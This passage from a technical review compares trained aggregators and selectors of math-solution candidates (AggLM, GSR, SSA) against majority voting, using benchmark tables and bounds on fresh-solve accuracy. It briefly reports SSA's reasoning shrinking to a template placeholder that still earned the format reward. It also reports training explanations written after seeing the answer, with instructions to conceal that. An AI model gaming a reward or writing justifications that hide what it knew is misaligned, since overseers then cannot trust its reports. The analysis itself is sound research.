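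An aggregation call on a reasoning model can take as much compute as generating a new solution, so Toshniwal and colleagues compared voting and selection using the same total number of calls. One system used all its calls to generate candidates and then voted. The other generated half as many candidates and used the remaining calls for selection. With QwQ-32B and 32 calls, selection scored 71.9% and voting 68.0%. With the stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528, selection won by 87.1% to 84.4% at 32 calls but lost by 0.4 points at eight.

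In 2026 Toshniwal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a selector from Qwen3-1.7B, the same model AggLM starts from, rewarding it for choosing a correct candidate. Each set of candidates in the training data contained at least one correct solution, but no more than half were correct, so the model never had a correct majority to follow.

Before training, the selector was barely better than choosing at random, with 48.8% on AIME24 against 45.4% for a single attempt. After training it reached 65.0%, close to an untrained selector with 8 billion parameters. Both papers used eight candidates from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B on three of the same contests, so their gains over voting can be set side by side, in percentage points:

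| Candidates | Method | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AggLM | +2.8 | +4.1 | +5.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trained selector | +1.7 | +1.6 | +11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | AggLM | +0.8 | +1.0 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained selector | +2.0 | +1.7 | +6.3 |

These figures come from different papers, so it isn't safe to conclude from them that selection is better. The papers used different candidates. The ceilings in the selector paper are exact multiples of one problem in 30, which suggests that it used a single set of eight candidates per problem, while Zhao and colleagues averaged over 16 sets. The 11.3 points on HMMT25 are also due in large part to majority voting doing no better there than a single attempt.

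A 1.7-billion-parameter model can learn to select about as well as AggLM would need to if it reached its scores by selection alone. On its own candidate sets, the trained selector chose a correct answer on 93% of the AIME24 problems where at least one candidate was correct, 90% on AIME25 and 68% on HMMT25. AggLM would need rates of 92%, 81% and 72%.

### Aggregators and selectors on the same candidates

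A fair comparison would train the same model both ways and give both versions the same candidates. Each published comparison fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

The closest comparison is by Wang and colleagues, who gave several trained selectors GSR's own candidates, four per problem. The best selector, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that reasons before it judges, averaged 70.9% over five benchmarks, against 70.5% for voting and 73.6% for GSR as aggregator. This favours aggregation, but GSR had been trained to refine candidates, and the selectors had not been trained on candidates like these. An outside aggregator, the 8-billion-parameter model from *CoT-based Synthesizer*, scored 69.6%, below voting. Familiarity with the task and the candidates may therefore matter more than being able to write a new solution.

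The result was reversed on programming problems. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had untrained models compare candidates in pairs, score both, and concentrate on the pairs hardest to separate. On LiveCodeBench-v6, a set of 131 recent coding problems, GPT-OSS-20B (an open model from OpenAI) reached 76% by choosing among 16 candidates with 48 comparisons. Recursive self-aggregation, in which the model repeatedly merges groups of four candidates into new ones, peaked at a lower accuracy and used more model calls. Singh and colleagues argue that the value of aggregation is unclear as long as it rarely exceeds the highest accuracy possible by selecting from the original candidates, since a strong enough selector could reach that accuracy without rewriting anything. They also combined the two methods. On AIME 2025, selecting the better candidates between rounds of aggregation reached 93.3%,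 sooner than aggregation alone reached a similar score.

Other comparisons of untrained methods are close when the answer is short. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), synthesis is competitive with the best selection methods on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It disagrees with the majority vote on only 5% to 7% of questions, so it can beat voting by at most 5 to 7 percentage points. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) compares an aggregator that reads eight final answers with a weak baseline, a selector that takes the answer with the highest stated confidence without reading the others. Across three models and three question sets with single answers, the aggregator won five of the nine comparisons, tied one and lost three.

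### What a gain over voting rules out

AggLM's lead rules out pure vote counting but leaves the other routes open. Two further experiments by Zhao and colleagues narrow the possibilities.

AggLM, which is built on Qwen3-1.7B, was also tested on candidates from the stronger Qwen3-8B. It scored 82.4% and 79.7% on the two AIME exams, where majority voting on the same candidates scored 81.6% and 78.7%. On the two HMMT exams it scored 53.0% and 60.7%, compared with 44.6% and 56.4% for voting. Qwen3-1.7B could not have come near AggLM's scores by solving the problems itself, so AggLM must have drawn on the candidates. It may have used little more than their final answers, since voting uses only those and did nearly as well on AIME. The HMMT results do suggest real judgement, because a model that solves less than a quarter of those problems alone beat voting over a much better solver's candidates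 by 8.4 and 4.3 points. All four of AggLM's scores are below pass@8.

The other experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B as an ordinary solver on the same problems. Its single attempts scored 49.8%, 37.2%, 27.2% and 23.7% on the four contests. These scores are well below AggLM's, so more practice at solving does not fully explain AggLM's performance.

The remaining possibility is that the aggregator selects a candidate when one looks right and solves the problem again when none does. How much it re-solves is easy to underestimate, because aggregation training also makes a model better at solving problems. When Aggarwal and colleagues applied AggLM-style training to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average accuracy after aggregation on three contests rose from 51.4% to 56.9%. The accuracy of single attempts also rose, from 44.7% to 47.8%, although the training never rewarded them. A candidate-free comparison like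 the one Farmanfarmaian proposes therefore has to use the trained aggregator, since the original model would set the baseline too low.

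## Accuracy when few or none of the candidates are correct

An evaluator can find where an aggregator's extra correct answers come from by grading the candidates, grouping the candidate sets by the number correct, $c$, and measuring the aggregator's accuracy in each group. This accuracy is the $A(c)$ used in the earlier calculations.

Sets in which every candidate is wrong ($c = 0$) are the most interesting, because neither shortcuts nor selection can produce a correct answer. If the grading is right, a correct output on such a set must come from synthesis or from solving the problem from scratch.

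### GSR's training data

Wang and colleagues, at Microsoft and Peking University, ran this test on GSR. They trained GSR by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs, so its results don't show what an aggregator would learn from reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues built the examples from 56,000 competition-style problems of medium difficulty. The student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attempted each problem six times. For each problem, they put its correct attempts into a set of four and filled the remaining places with wrong ones. The all-wrong sets they deliberately kept therefore come only from problems on which the student failed all six attempts.

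A stronger model, QwQ-32B, then read each set and wrote up to ten refined solutions. Wang and colleagues kept only solutions with the correct final answer, which left 184,000 refinement examples. They added 184,000 examples of solving a problem directly and trained the student on both.

The filter checks only the answer. When QwQ-32B was given four wrong attempts by a much weaker model, it may often have ignored them and solved the problem itself, and the student would then have learned to do the same. Refinement examples evidently teach a good deal of ordinary problem solving. In a smaller experiment, with 20,000 examples, training on refinement alone doubled the student's single-attempt accuracy on AIME24, from 13.2% to 26.4%.

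### GSR's results by number of correct candidates

These are GSR's results on AIME24, with four candidates per set:

| Correct candidates | Outputs | Correct outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 260 | 260 | 100% |
| 3 | 156 | 152 | 97.4% |
| 2 | 144 | 129 | 89.6% |
| 1 | 128 | 77 | 60.2% |
| 0 | 272 | 16 | 5.9% |

With one correct candidate, voting scores 18.8%, so GSR is more than three times as accurate. When every candidate is wrong, GSR still produces the correct answer 5.9% of the time. On the other four benchmarks, it does so 4.5% of the time on AIME25, 9.0% on the 2022 and 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), 3.4% on MATH-500 and 4.4% on OlympiadBench.

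Most of GSR's lead over voting on AIME24 comes from sets with one correct candidate. GSR got 634 of the 960 outputs right, while voting's 60.0% corresponds to 576, so GSR's net gain was 58. It gained 53 on sets with one correct candidate and 16 on all-wrong sets, but lost 11 on sets with two or three correct candidates, where it sometimes abandons an answer that voting would have returned. If GSR had got every all-wrong set wrong, it would still have beaten voting by 4.4 percentage points.

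The 16 recoveries are also fewer independent events than they seem. Wang and colleagues split 32 attempts at each problem into eight sets of four and collected 32 outputs per problem, apparently four from each set. If so, the 272 outputs on all-wrong sets came from 68 sets, and all 16 recoveries could have come from a single problem.

### Could GSR have solved these problems alone?

Wang and colleagues treat the recoveries as proof that GSR has learned a general refinement skill, because they occur on all five benchmarks. But a general ability to solve problems would produce the same pattern. GSR's prompt encourages new solutions, and its outputs are long enough to contain one. On AIME24, it writes about 8,900 tokens when refining candidates and 13,200 when solving a problem directly.

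Wang and colleagues don't report how often a fresh solve succeeds on the problems behind the all-wrong sets, but their counts allow an estimate. By the earlier formula, a fresh solve's accuracy on all-wrong sets, $A_{\text{fresh}}(0)$, is the chance that four attempts fail and a fifth succeeds, divided by the chance that four attempts fail. Sets of four don't determine this exactly, but they do limit it. Let $n_0$, $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of outputs on sets with zero, one and two correct candidates. Then, apart from sampling error,

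$$\frac{(n_1/4)^2}{n_0\,(n_1/4+n_2/6)} \;\le\; A_{\text{fresh}}(0) \;\le\; \frac{n_1/4}{n_0}, \qquad A_{\text{fresh}}(1) \;\le\; \frac{n_2/6}{n_1/4+n_2/6}.$$

The upper limit on $A_{\text{fresh}}(0)$ holds because four failures followed by a success can't be more common than three failures followed by a success. The latter is one of four equally likely orders for a set with exactly one correct candidate, which gives the $n_1/4$. The other two limits follow from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

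For AIME24, $n_0 = 272$, $n_1 = 128$ and $n_2 = 144$, so a fresh solve should succeed on 6.7% to 11.8% of the all-wrong sets. GSR succeeds on 5.9%. The same calculation for all five benchmarks gives, in percent:

| | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-wrong sets, as a share of all sets | 28 | 44 | 12 | 4 | 25 |
| GSR, no correct candidate | 5.9 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
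| Fresh solve, estimated range | 6.7–11.8 | 4.7–7.6 | 4.1–9.0 | 10.8–17.6 | 4.1–6.8 |
| GSR, one correct candidate | 60.2 | 65.6 | 53.6 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Fresh solve, estimated maximum | 42.9 | 37.7 | 54.3 | 38.7 | 39.1 |

GSR's recovery rate does not exceed what fresh solves could achieve on any benchmark. On MATH-500, GSR made 11 recoveries, while fresh solves should have produced at least 35. The shortfalls on the two AIME exams are small enough to be sampling error. GSR may still synthesize correct answers on some candidate sets while wrong candidates lower its accuracy on others, but the recoveries are not evidence that it does.

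When one candidate is correct, by contrast, GSR beats the highest possible estimate for a fresh solve on four of the five benchmarks, by 10 to 28 points, and roughly equals it on AMC. Voting can't explain these scores either, since a lone correct candidate can at most tie for the most votes. GSR must be getting something from the candidates, most likely the correct answer that one of them contains. This is good evidence of selection by judgement, the weaker kind of genuine aggregation.

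The same arithmetic explains how GSR scored 63.2% with two candidates, above the selection ceiling of 62.5%. The counts give an exact estimate in this case because it involves only three attempts. A fresh solve would succeed on 15.6% of the pairs in which both candidates are wrong. These pairs make up 37.5% of the total, so solving them afresh would add 5.8 points. GSR could then miss the correct answer in 8% of the remaining pairs and still reach 63.2%.

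A direct comparison is better than these limits and can take little extra compute. An evaluator who already has 32 attempts per problem can average the success rates across problems, weighting each by the number of all-wrong sets it produced. Farmanfarmaian instead ran new solves for every set and found that an untrained 4-billion-parameter model did worse with four wrong candidates than without them.

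### A recovery in detail

Wang and colleagues give a detailed example of GSR recovering from wrong candidates. Triangle ABC has circumcentre O, incentre I, circumradius 13 and inradius 6, with IA perpendicular to OI, and the task is to find AB · AC. The four candidates answer 384, 26√39, 312 and 26, and GSR correctly answers 468.

GSR's working shows that 384 would follow if the triangle had a right angle at A, but that such a triangle violates the perpendicularity condition. GSR then computes the sine and cosine of angle A. The working identifies an error that candidate 2, which used the same approach, made in the next step. GSR keeps the sine and cosine values and finishes with a different method. This is more specific than the AggLM example with the answer 510, because the working identifies both what to keep and where candidate 2 went wrong.

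GSR's solution would be stronger evidence if readers could compare it with candidate 2, but the published version cuts the candidates down to little more than their final answers. GSR uses the formula $IA = 2R\sin(A/2)$, where $R$ is the circumradius. The formula is false for most triangles but holds in this one because IA and OI are perpendicular. If candidate 2 contained the same unusual step, GSR probably took it from there. Most of the other steps are textbook geometry that the model could have produced unaided.

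Wang and colleagues added comments to the transcript that describe GSR as diagnosing the candidates' flaws, but the comments are not reliable. In one, they fault candidates 3 and 4 for using the incorrect formula $OI^2 = R^2 - 2Rr$, where $r$ is the inradius. That formula is correct, because it is equivalent to the correct formula $OI^2 = R(R - 2r)$.

### Sets that only look all-wrong

The test depends on grading every candidate correctly. Suppose three of four candidates are wrong and the fourth reaches the right answer, but the grading program can't match its format or extracts a different number that appears earlier. The evaluator would count all four as wrong, and an aggregator that copied the fourth answer in a cleaner form would appear to have recovered from four mistakes. Qi and colleagues attribute most of the apparent recoveries in their data to extraction failures of this kind.

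Since recoveries are rare, a few grading errors could account for all of them. The 68 all-wrong sets on AIME24 contain 272 candidates. If the grader had marked four correct candidates wrong, in four different sets, and GSR had copied the right answer each time, that would produce all 16 recoveries. This error rate of 1.5% is not very likely on AIME, where every answer is a whole number and Wang and colleagues used a grading program designed to handle varied formats. Grading errors are more of a worry on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, where many answers are expressions that can be written in several ways.

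Farmanfarmaian measured how much the grading rule matters. The main experiment took the first valid answer in each attempt as its final answer. Almost all attempts continued past that point, and taking the last answer instead would have changed the grade of about a fifth of them. Of the 220 sets in which every candidate was wrong under the first rule, 178 were also all wrong under the second. The other 42 each contained at least one candidate that the second rule would count as correct.

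The ambiguity affected this experiment less than it might have, because Farmanfarmaian cut off each candidate at its first answer, so the aggregator never saw any later correction. An aggregator that sees whole candidates could copy such a correction. The simplest protection is to keep only the sets that are all-wrong under both rules, as Farmanfarmaian did in a repeat of the analysis, and to search the candidates' text for the correct answer.

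Unfinished candidates cause a similar difficulty. An attempt that stops one line before the end counts as wrong because it has no final answer, even though its reasoning is almost complete. An aggregator that adds the last line meets the definition of synthesis because it has repaired a candidate, but it has done very little. Reporting candidate sets with these near-complete attempts separately would prevent them from inflating the recovery rate.

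### Harder problems produce more all-wrong sets

If a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, all four candidates in a set will be wrong about 66% of the time. If it solves the problem on 70% of attempts, this happens less than 1% of the time. All-wrong sets therefore come mostly from problems the model rarely solves, and a low recovery rate on them is weak evidence of how well it would repair mistakes on ordinary problems.

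This also makes recovery rates difficult to compare between benchmarks. GSR's lowest rate, 3.4%, is on MATH-500, where it solves 90.6% of problems in a single attempt. Only 4% of the candidate sets there are all-wrong, and they come from the few problems it still fails to solve. Comparisons between models have the same problem if each model reads its own candidates, because the better solver's all-wrong sets come from harder problems. Giving both models the same sets would remove this difference, though the better solver would still solve more of the problems from scratch.

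Farmanfarmaian divided the all-wrong sets by whether the model had solved the problem at least once in 24 attempts. Of the 55 problems that supplied the sets, 24 had no correct attempt, and these account for 96 of the 220 sets. On AIME 2025, the aggregator never recovered the answer to these problems but scored 33.3% on the rest. Its overall recovery rate of 22.2% averages these two rates, so it depends on how many sets of each kind the evaluator included.

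The February 2025 HMMT did not follow this pattern. The aggregator recovered 10.0% of the sets from problems with no correct attempt, and 7.7% of the others. Its six correct outputs on problems that the model had failed 24 times don't prove synthesis, because 24 failures don't show that a problem is beyond the model. Fresh solves of the same problems succeeded four times in as many tries as the aggregator had.

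### Grouping sets by agreement

Zhao and colleagues divided AggLM's results by the size of the largest group of candidates with the same answer. AggLM's lead over voting is concentrated where this group is small. This division needs no reference answers, so a developer could use it in a running system by accepting the vote when most candidates agree and calling the aggregator only when they don't.

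The breakdown by size of the largest answer group is less useful for explaining AggLM's gains, because each category mixes sets with different numbers of correct candidates. If all eight candidates give different answers, the set has one correct candidate or none. If the largest group of matching answers has two members, the set may have two, one or none. The breakdown therefore doesn't show whether AggLM gained on these sets by selecting a lone correct answer or by producing a correct answer that no candidate gave. GSR gained most where exactly one candidate was correct, so selection seems the more likely source of AggLM's gains too, although the two models learned in different ways.

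When most candidates agree, AggLM only matches the accuracy of majority voting. So if it sometimes corrects a mistake that most candidates share, it must also reject a correct majority answer about as often.

### When every candidate agrees

In *Beyond Consensus*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) have a language model read the complete working of several agents. They report that it recovers correct solutions even when the agents agree unanimously. They also report that its beneficial corrections consistently outnumber the harmful ones, and call this the aggregation paradox.

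Self-Consistent Mixture of Agents rewords the problem without changing its meaning, so that a single model produces different lines of reasoning. The aggregator runs on every problem, even when all the attempts agree, and a step called anchored refinement is meant to protect correct majorities. The system scores 91.1% on 90 AIME problems, 73.2% on the 198 questions of GPQA and 62.6% on 171 hard programming problems. These scores cover all candidate sets, so they don't isolate the effect of overturning a unanimous answer.

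When every candidate gives the same wrong answer, there is no correct answer to select, so selection can't explain the recoveries. Fadnavis and colleagues attribute the aggregator's gains to correct intermediate steps in minority solutions, which voting discards. That makes sense when the candidates are split, but when they are unanimous, the useful steps would have to come from attempts that all reached the same wrong answer. This is possible, since two attempts can go wrong at different points and still reach the same answer. The aggregator may also have solved the problem afresh, and counting beneficial and harmful changes doesn't distinguish between these explanations. On multiple-choice questions such as GPQA's, an aggregator that rejects a unanimous wrong answer and guesses among the other three options will also be right a third of the time by chance.

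The balance of benefit and harm depends heavily on how often unanimous answers are right. Let $u$ be the share of unanimous sets with the right answer, $r$ the aggregator's recovery rate on the wrong ones and $h$ the rate at which it spoils the right ones. Its net gain on unanimous sets is

$$(1-u)\,r - u\,h.$$

If 95% of unanimous answers are right, the recovery rate must be more than 19 times the rate of harm for the aggregator to improve accuracy. An aggregator can meet this condition even with a low recovery rate, by overriding unanimous answers very rarely.

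Across the five benchmarks, GSR gave a wrong answer in 24 of the 13,528 cases where all four candidates were correct, and a correct answer in 177 of the 3,852 cases where all four were wrong. The wrong candidates in a set may have had different answers. OlympiadBench accounted for 117 of the 177 recoveries. On MATH-500, gains and losses were nearly equal, with GSR recovering 11 answers and losing 12.

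## Whether the final answer was copied or new

Grouping candidate sets by how many candidates are correct shows where an aggregator succeeds. *Output tracing* adds to this by comparing the aggregator's final answer with the candidates' answers, which requires no further model runs. The final answer is a copy if at least one candidate gave it, and new otherwise.

In the pen problem, an output of 69 is a correct copy, 71 is a wrong copy, and 68 would be a new wrong answer. If the aggregator were given only C and D, 69 would be a correct new answer. A correct answer can be new only if every candidate is wrong. If an aggregator works out 69 without using candidates A to D, tracing still labels the answer a copy because it matches one of them.

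### The Sample Set Aggregator

Qi and colleagues traced the outputs of their Sample Set Aggregator (SSA), which they trained with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. All three versions started from Qwen2.5 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to reason at length. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote five candidates for each training problem from GSM8K and MATH. The researchers then removed sets that were too long or had too few valid answers, which left about 17,400.

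Under its prompt, SSA should first choose the correct answer from those proposed. If none is correct, it should combine them to produce a new, correct answer.

As in AggLM's training, SSA writes eight outputs per set, and those that score above average become more likely. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0.05 for the right format alone. The training algorithm, Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), converts the eight rewards $r_i$ into advantages, which determine how strongly it encourages or discourages each output:

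$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two outputs are correct and six are wrong but well formatted, the advantages are about 1.7 and −0.6.

These are the scores with five candidates from the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| | GSM8K | MATH | AIME24 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 89.0 | 64.0 | 10.0 | 37.5 | 27.0 |
| Majority voting | 91.7 | 68.2 | 10.0 | 47.5 | 31.0 |
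| SSA, 0.5B | 92.7 | 75.4 | 10.0 | 57.5 | 38.0 |
| SSA, 3B | 93.3 | 76.8 | 13.3 | 57.5 | 39.8 |
| Selection ceiling (pass@5) | 95.5 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 41.1 |

On MATH, the 3B model beats voting by 8.6 points and comes within 1.2 points of the ceiling. The gain came from training. When Qi and colleagues prompted an untrained 3B model to pick the consensus answer, it scored only 42.8%.

The lead varies with the kind of answer. On MATH and OlympiadBench, where many answers are expressions, the 3B model closes 88% and 87% of the gap between voting and the ceiling. On GSM8K and AIME, where every answer is a number, it closes 42% and 50%, though the AIME figure rests on a single problem. Some of the lead on MATH and OlympiadBench may therefore come from rewriting answers in a form that the grading program can read.

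SSA's accuracy depends much more on which model wrote the candidates than on SSA's own size. Its three versions average 64.4% to 64.5% over the five benchmarks with candidates from Qwen2.5-32B, and 54.1% to 56.1% with candidates from the 7B model. Voting on the 32B candidates averages 59.5%. If SSA were solving the problems from scratch, better candidates would not help it, and the 3B version should do much better than the 0.5B one.

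### Where the 3B model's answers came from

Qi and colleagues sorted the 3B model's answers by whether a correct candidate was present and whether the answer was a copy. The figures are percentages of all problems:

| | GSM8K | MATH | AIME24 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A candidate was correct** | | | | | |
| Copied, correct | 87.7 | 75.6 | 13.3 | 52.5 | 34.9 |
| Copied, wrong | 2.3 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 5.6 |
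| New, wrong | 0.2 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| **No candidate was correct** | | | | | |
| New, correct | 5.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Copied, wrong | 3.3 | 9.4 | 23.3 | 12.5 | 27.6 |
| New, wrong | 1.0 | 3.6 | 50.0 | 7.5 | 24.6 |

On MATH, the final answer is correct and copied from a candidate in 75.6% of all cases, and correct and new in 3.6%, so about 95% of the correct answers match a candidate. Qi and colleagues read the correct new answers by hand and traced most of them to failed answer extraction.

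The GSM8K figures support this explanation. The table lists 9.8% of GSM8K problems as having no correct candidate, but a pass@5 of 95.5% implies only 4.5%, so the two figures must match answers differently. The 5.3-point gap is almost as large as the 5.5% share of correct new answers, so nearly all of those answers could be copies that the matching missed.

Qi and colleagues describe the whole table as covering five candidates, but the MATH column's accuracy (79.2%) and share of problems with a correct candidate (83.4%) match their results for 15. Voting over 15 candidates scored 71.6%, so SSA's lead on MATH is 7.6 points, with 4.0 from correct copies and 3.6 from correct new answers. If most of the new answers are extraction failures, nearly half of the lead provides little evidence of how well SSA judges solutions.

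When no candidate is correct, SSA often repeats a wrong one. On MATH, it did so on 9.4% of problems and wrote a new wrong answer on 3.6%. Qi and colleagues describe the repeated answer as the majority answer, which a model that had learned to vote would also return. On AIME, new wrong answers were twice as common as wrong copies. Wrong answers to AIME problems seldom agree, so there may often have been no majority to follow.

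SSA sometimes writes answers of its own on hard problems, but they are nearly always wrong. All 18 of its new answers on AIME were wrong, as were seven of nine on AMC. Three of the new AIME answers and four of the new AMC answers replaced a correct answer that a candidate had given.

### Reasoning that shrank to a template

SSA's outputs became much shorter early in training at all three model sizes. The prompt asks for reasoning followed by an answer, and uses the placeholder "reasoning process here" for the reasoning. The trained models often just repeated the placeholder and then gave an answer.

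In one published example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The correct profit is $70,000, because the increase applies to the purchase price. One candidate applies it to the full $130,000 and gets a profit of $195,000. SSA's entire output is the placeholder followed by 195000.

Reasoning models usually write more as reinforcement learning goes on, but SSA writes less. Qi and colleagues suggest this is because the candidates already contain the detailed work. The reward may also have contributed, since the placeholder satisfies the format requirement as well as real reasoning. GRPO's formula, as they give it, also divides each output's contribution by its length, so each token of a short correct output is reinforced more than each token of a long one. For wrong outputs, this division favours length, but most of SSA's answers to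 problems like those in its training set are correct.

To test whether the reasoning mattered, Qi and colleagues trained versions that give only an answer. With five candidates and training on GSM8K alone, these versions scored 0.9 to 1.3 points lower on average than versions with a reasoning section. Some individual differences were larger. On MATH, the 1.5B model lost 8.4 points without the reasoning section, while the 0.5B model gained 3.8.

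This test is weak evidence that reasoning is unnecessary for aggregation. The models with a reasoning section probably wrote little in it, so the test mostly compared an empty section with no section.

Another version of SSA did write readable reasoning. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote explanations for about 7,500 GSM8K candidate sets, and SSA learned to imitate those explanations before reinforcement learning. This 3B version averaged 54.8% on the five mathematics benchmarks, slightly below the 56.1% averaged by the version trained with reinforcement learning alone.

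Outside mathematics, the order was reversed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 39.8%, while voting scored 49.2% and the version with readable reasoning scored 50.4%. An aggregator that had learned only to count votes would have matched voting, so this version must have learned something else from its mathematics training that did not transfer. On the *SSA* project's web page, Qi, Ye and colleagues conclude that readable reasoning is probably unnecessary for benchmark accuracy but makes the aggregator somewhat more robust on other tasks.

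SSA's short outputs may also reflect the model it was trained from. Zhao and colleagues stress the value of starting from a reasoning model and training on a balanced mix of easy and hard sets. Their AggLM still writes thousands of tokens per answer.

### Removing the last tenth of each candidate

If SSA could only copy, it should fail when the candidates' final answers are missing. Qi and colleagues tested this by cutting off the last 10% of every candidate. These are the 3B model's scores, in percent, with and without the cut:

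| Training | Candidates | GSM8K | MATH | AIME24 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | Complete | 93.3 | 76.8 | 13.3 | 57.5 | 39.8 | 56.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Cut | 74.2 | 52.8 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 23.0 | 34.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Complete | 92.7 | 77.2 | 13.3 | 52.5 | 38.4 | 54.8 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Cut | 90.0 | 67.8 | 6.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 | 47.1 |

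Qi and colleagues argue that pure copying would score zero, so SSA must be able to synthesize. But cutting the last tenth of a solution can leave an earlier statement of its result, which an aggregator could copy. Even when the cut removes the result, little work may remain. In the pen problem, it removes only "69." from candidate A and leaves "84 − 15 =", so the aggregator only has to do one subtraction.

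SSA may also have reached some correct answers by solving the problems from scratch, and the test doesn't measure its accuracy when it sees only the problem. But the version that learned to write reasoning averages 47.1% with cut candidates, while the 7B model that wrote the candidates averages 45.5% on a single complete attempt. As a 3B model from the same family, this version is unlikely to do better than that by itself, so it probably continued the candidates' unfinished work.

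The version trained by reinforcement learning alone averages 34.5%, which it might have reached with little or no help from the candidates. The cut lowered its average by 21.6 points, compared with 7.7 for the version that writes reasoning. This is the best evidence that the shrinking outputs hurt performance. A model that goes straight to an answer can do well when the candidates include the correct one, but it has no space to write out missing steps.

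In a published AMC example, the task is to compute $2^3 - 1^3 + 4^3 - 3^3 + \dots + 18^3 - 17^3$. The version that writes reasoning continues from the truncated candidates and reaches the correct answer, 3159, which appears in none of them.

### How the labels can mislead

An answer labeled "copied" may come from careful selection or from vote counting. SSA's placeholder reasoning doesn't show which one happened, because a model can compare the candidates internally before it writes anything. SSA outperforms voting, which suggests that it does compare them in some way.

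An answer that matches a candidate may be a coincidence. In Farmanfarmaian's experiment on AIME problems where every candidate was wrong, 37% of the model's wrong answers matched a candidate when it solved the problems without seeing the candidates, compared with 85% when it had read them.

Extraction errors can make new answers look copied, and vice versa. Farmanfarmaian initially scored the first valid answer in each output, which can be a candidate's answer that the aggregator only mentions. Of the 161 outputs that this rule matched to a wrong candidate, 15 no longer matched one when the last answer was scored instead. In nine of those 15, the aggregator had mentioned a candidate's answer and then given the correct one.

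When the aggregator gives a correct new answer, it may have solved the problem from scratch, and some prompts include instructions to do so. *HeavySkill* (2026) describes a system that runs several reasoning agents in parallel, with an instruction for the aggregator to reason independently if all of them are wrong. A new answer from that system could result from following this instruction, without reusing any of the agents' steps.

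Reading the aggregator's explanation doesn't reliably resolve these cases, because the model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible evaluation to support it. SSA could have learned to do this from its training data. GPT-4.1 Nano wrote the explanations in that data after seeing the correct answer, and was instructed never to mention having seen it. The explanations therefore look like impartial evaluations of five candidates but justify an answer already known.

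### Tracing individual steps

Matching the steps of a solution as well as its final answer would be more informative, but harder. In the pen problem, the solution synthesized from C and D is 7 × 12 = 84, 84 − 10 = 74, 74 − 5 = 69. A program that matches numbers would correctly trace 84 to C. It would also trace 74 to D, where 74 is the wrong value of 7 × 12. The aggregator actually took D's method of subtracting 10 and then 5, so the program would credit D for the wrong thing.

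*ARBOR* (2026) describes a way to avoid such false matches within a single chain of reasoning. The system records each step's goal and the attempt it belongs to, then uses this record to decide whether the step repeats earlier work. In one puzzle, the model must make 24 from the numbers 2, 2, 3 and 3. It tries (3 × 2) × (3 + 2), gets 30 and rejects it, then returns to the same idea three steps later. The system links the second attempt to the first and records a repetition. An evaluator could in principle use the same approach to link an aggregator's steps to those of the candidates.

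Shorter candidates with clearly separated steps would make this easier. In *ODSA* (2026), a model summarises each attempt at a short-answer problem as a numbered list of steps, each with its intermediate result. These lists are mainly meant to save space and to keep the model that manages the attempts from re-solving the problem. They would also give an evaluator specific steps to match, although a summary can leave out the step that mattered.

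Some aggregators have to compare steps explicitly. *Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (2026) prompts reviewers to find the steps that most solutions share, identify where the solutions disagree, and write a new solution. It also tells them that shared steps are probably correct and need only brief verification. This can amount to majority voting on steps, so even when a solution demonstrably combines several candidates, its steps may have been chosen because most candidates shared them.

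Records of what an aggregator read are a more limited check. Lee and colleagues give their aggregator tools for searching the candidates' work and opening individual steps. A log of these tool calls could rule out the use of steps that never reached the aggregator, but it couldn't show that a step the aggregator opened affected the answer.

Most direct evidence of step reuse still comes from single examples, such as a case from recursive self-aggregation in which the model combined correct steps from several flawed attempts. Farmanfarmaian lists how often models recombine steps this way as an open question.

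Open-ended answers are easier to trace because a grader can score their parts separately. *KARL* describes a question from the PMBench benchmark about which companies care about a topic and why. The aggregator merged correct parts of several attempts into an answer that scored higher than any of them. Across PMBench, with five attempts per question, the aggregator beat every attempt on 23.7% of the questions. Selecting one of the attempts can't produce a better answer than all of them, but the percentage alone doesn't show how often the aggregator improved on the attempts by merging them and how often by doing new work.

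## Controlled experiments that remove or alter the candidates

An experimenter can test whether an aggregator needed a candidate, at least on average, by changing the aggregator's input and measuring how its accuracy changes. Tracing an answer back to a candidate doesn't show this. Farmanfarmaian (ETH Zurich, August 2026) ran the fullest experiment of this kind, giving one model the same problems with and without candidates.

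### The same model with and without candidates

Farmanfarmaian prompted Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to aggregate but did not train it. The model made 24 attempts at each of the 60 problems in AIME 2025 and the February 2025 HMMT. Farmanfarmaian built 472 sets of four candidates from these attempts and sorted the sets by whether none, one or at least two candidates were correct, the same grouping that Wang and colleagues used for GSR.

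The experiment has five conditions, or arms. In the aggregation arm, the model receives the problem and the four candidates and has to reuse correct reasoning, fix mistakes and work out the solution. In the answers-only arm, it receives the four final answers without any working. In the fresh-solve arm, it receives only the problem. These three arms use the same sampling settings and a 16,384-token output limit. The other two arms, majority voting and a perfect selector, need no further output from the model.

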